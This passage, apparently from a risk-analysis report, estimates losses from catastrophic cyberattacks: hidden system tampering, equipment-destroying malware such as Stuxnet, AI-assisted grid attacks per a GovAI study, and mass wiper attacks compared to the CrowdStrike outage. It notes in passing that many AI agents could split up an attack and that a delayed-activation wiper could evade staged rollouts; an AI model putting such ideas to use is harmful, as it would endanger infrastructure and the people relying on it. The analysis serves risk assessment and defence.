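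There is little evidence on how likely this is, as none of the major attacks in the recovery records involved secret changes on a large scale. But Hugging Face's precautionary rebuilds and Workday's maintenance shutdown suggest that a system can go out of service merely because its operators doubt it. Isolated backups help here only if someone kept a copy from before the first change and knows when that change was made.

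### What could exceed anything on record

A few very slow repairs can cost more than all the others combined. The single strike with ten-day repairs cost $30 billion. If 5% of the exposed output depended on equipment that took a year to replace, the damage would rise to $83 billion, and that 5% would account for two-thirds of it. Destroyed machinery could therefore push losses well beyond the historical range without a wider attack or a persistent attacker.

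Software can destroy machinery. Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel launched, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. But it may have set Iran back by only several months, and the head of the CIA at the time put the cost of the operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including spies and replica centrifuges for testing. The hackers who later cut power near Kyiv, in 2016, apparently also hoped to damage grid equipment, and those who attacked Kyivstar went after its base stations. Both of these attempts failed.

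GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The 2015 attack in Ukraine left 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours, a total of at most 1.35 million hours, compared with nearly 17 billion in the American scenario. The dollar figure is plausible, since the US disaster agency values lost electricity at $214 per person per day, which would give $150 billion.

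GovAI looked at attacks that destroy equipment and at attacks that start a cascading blackout and keep it going. It found no single technical skill that would make either kind of attack easy, in the way that elite exploits might make it easy to build worms. The main obstacle seems to be the size of the operation. This is reassuring if AI only makes individual hackers better at finding flaws, but less so if hundreds of agents can divide up the work. The agents would still need to learn how equipment behaves at many different sites, and a failed experiment on a live grid would alert its operators.

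A very wide wiper attack is more plausible than a week-long national blackout, because CrowdStrike's faulty update has already crashed 8.5 million computers by accident. If an attacker had sent a wiper to those computers, the damage would have been about $22 billion at Lloyd's cost per computer, or $145 billion at Halstead and Righetti's figure for NotPetya. Releasing updates in stages would probably stop such an attack early, unless the wiper was set to activate only after it had reached everyone.
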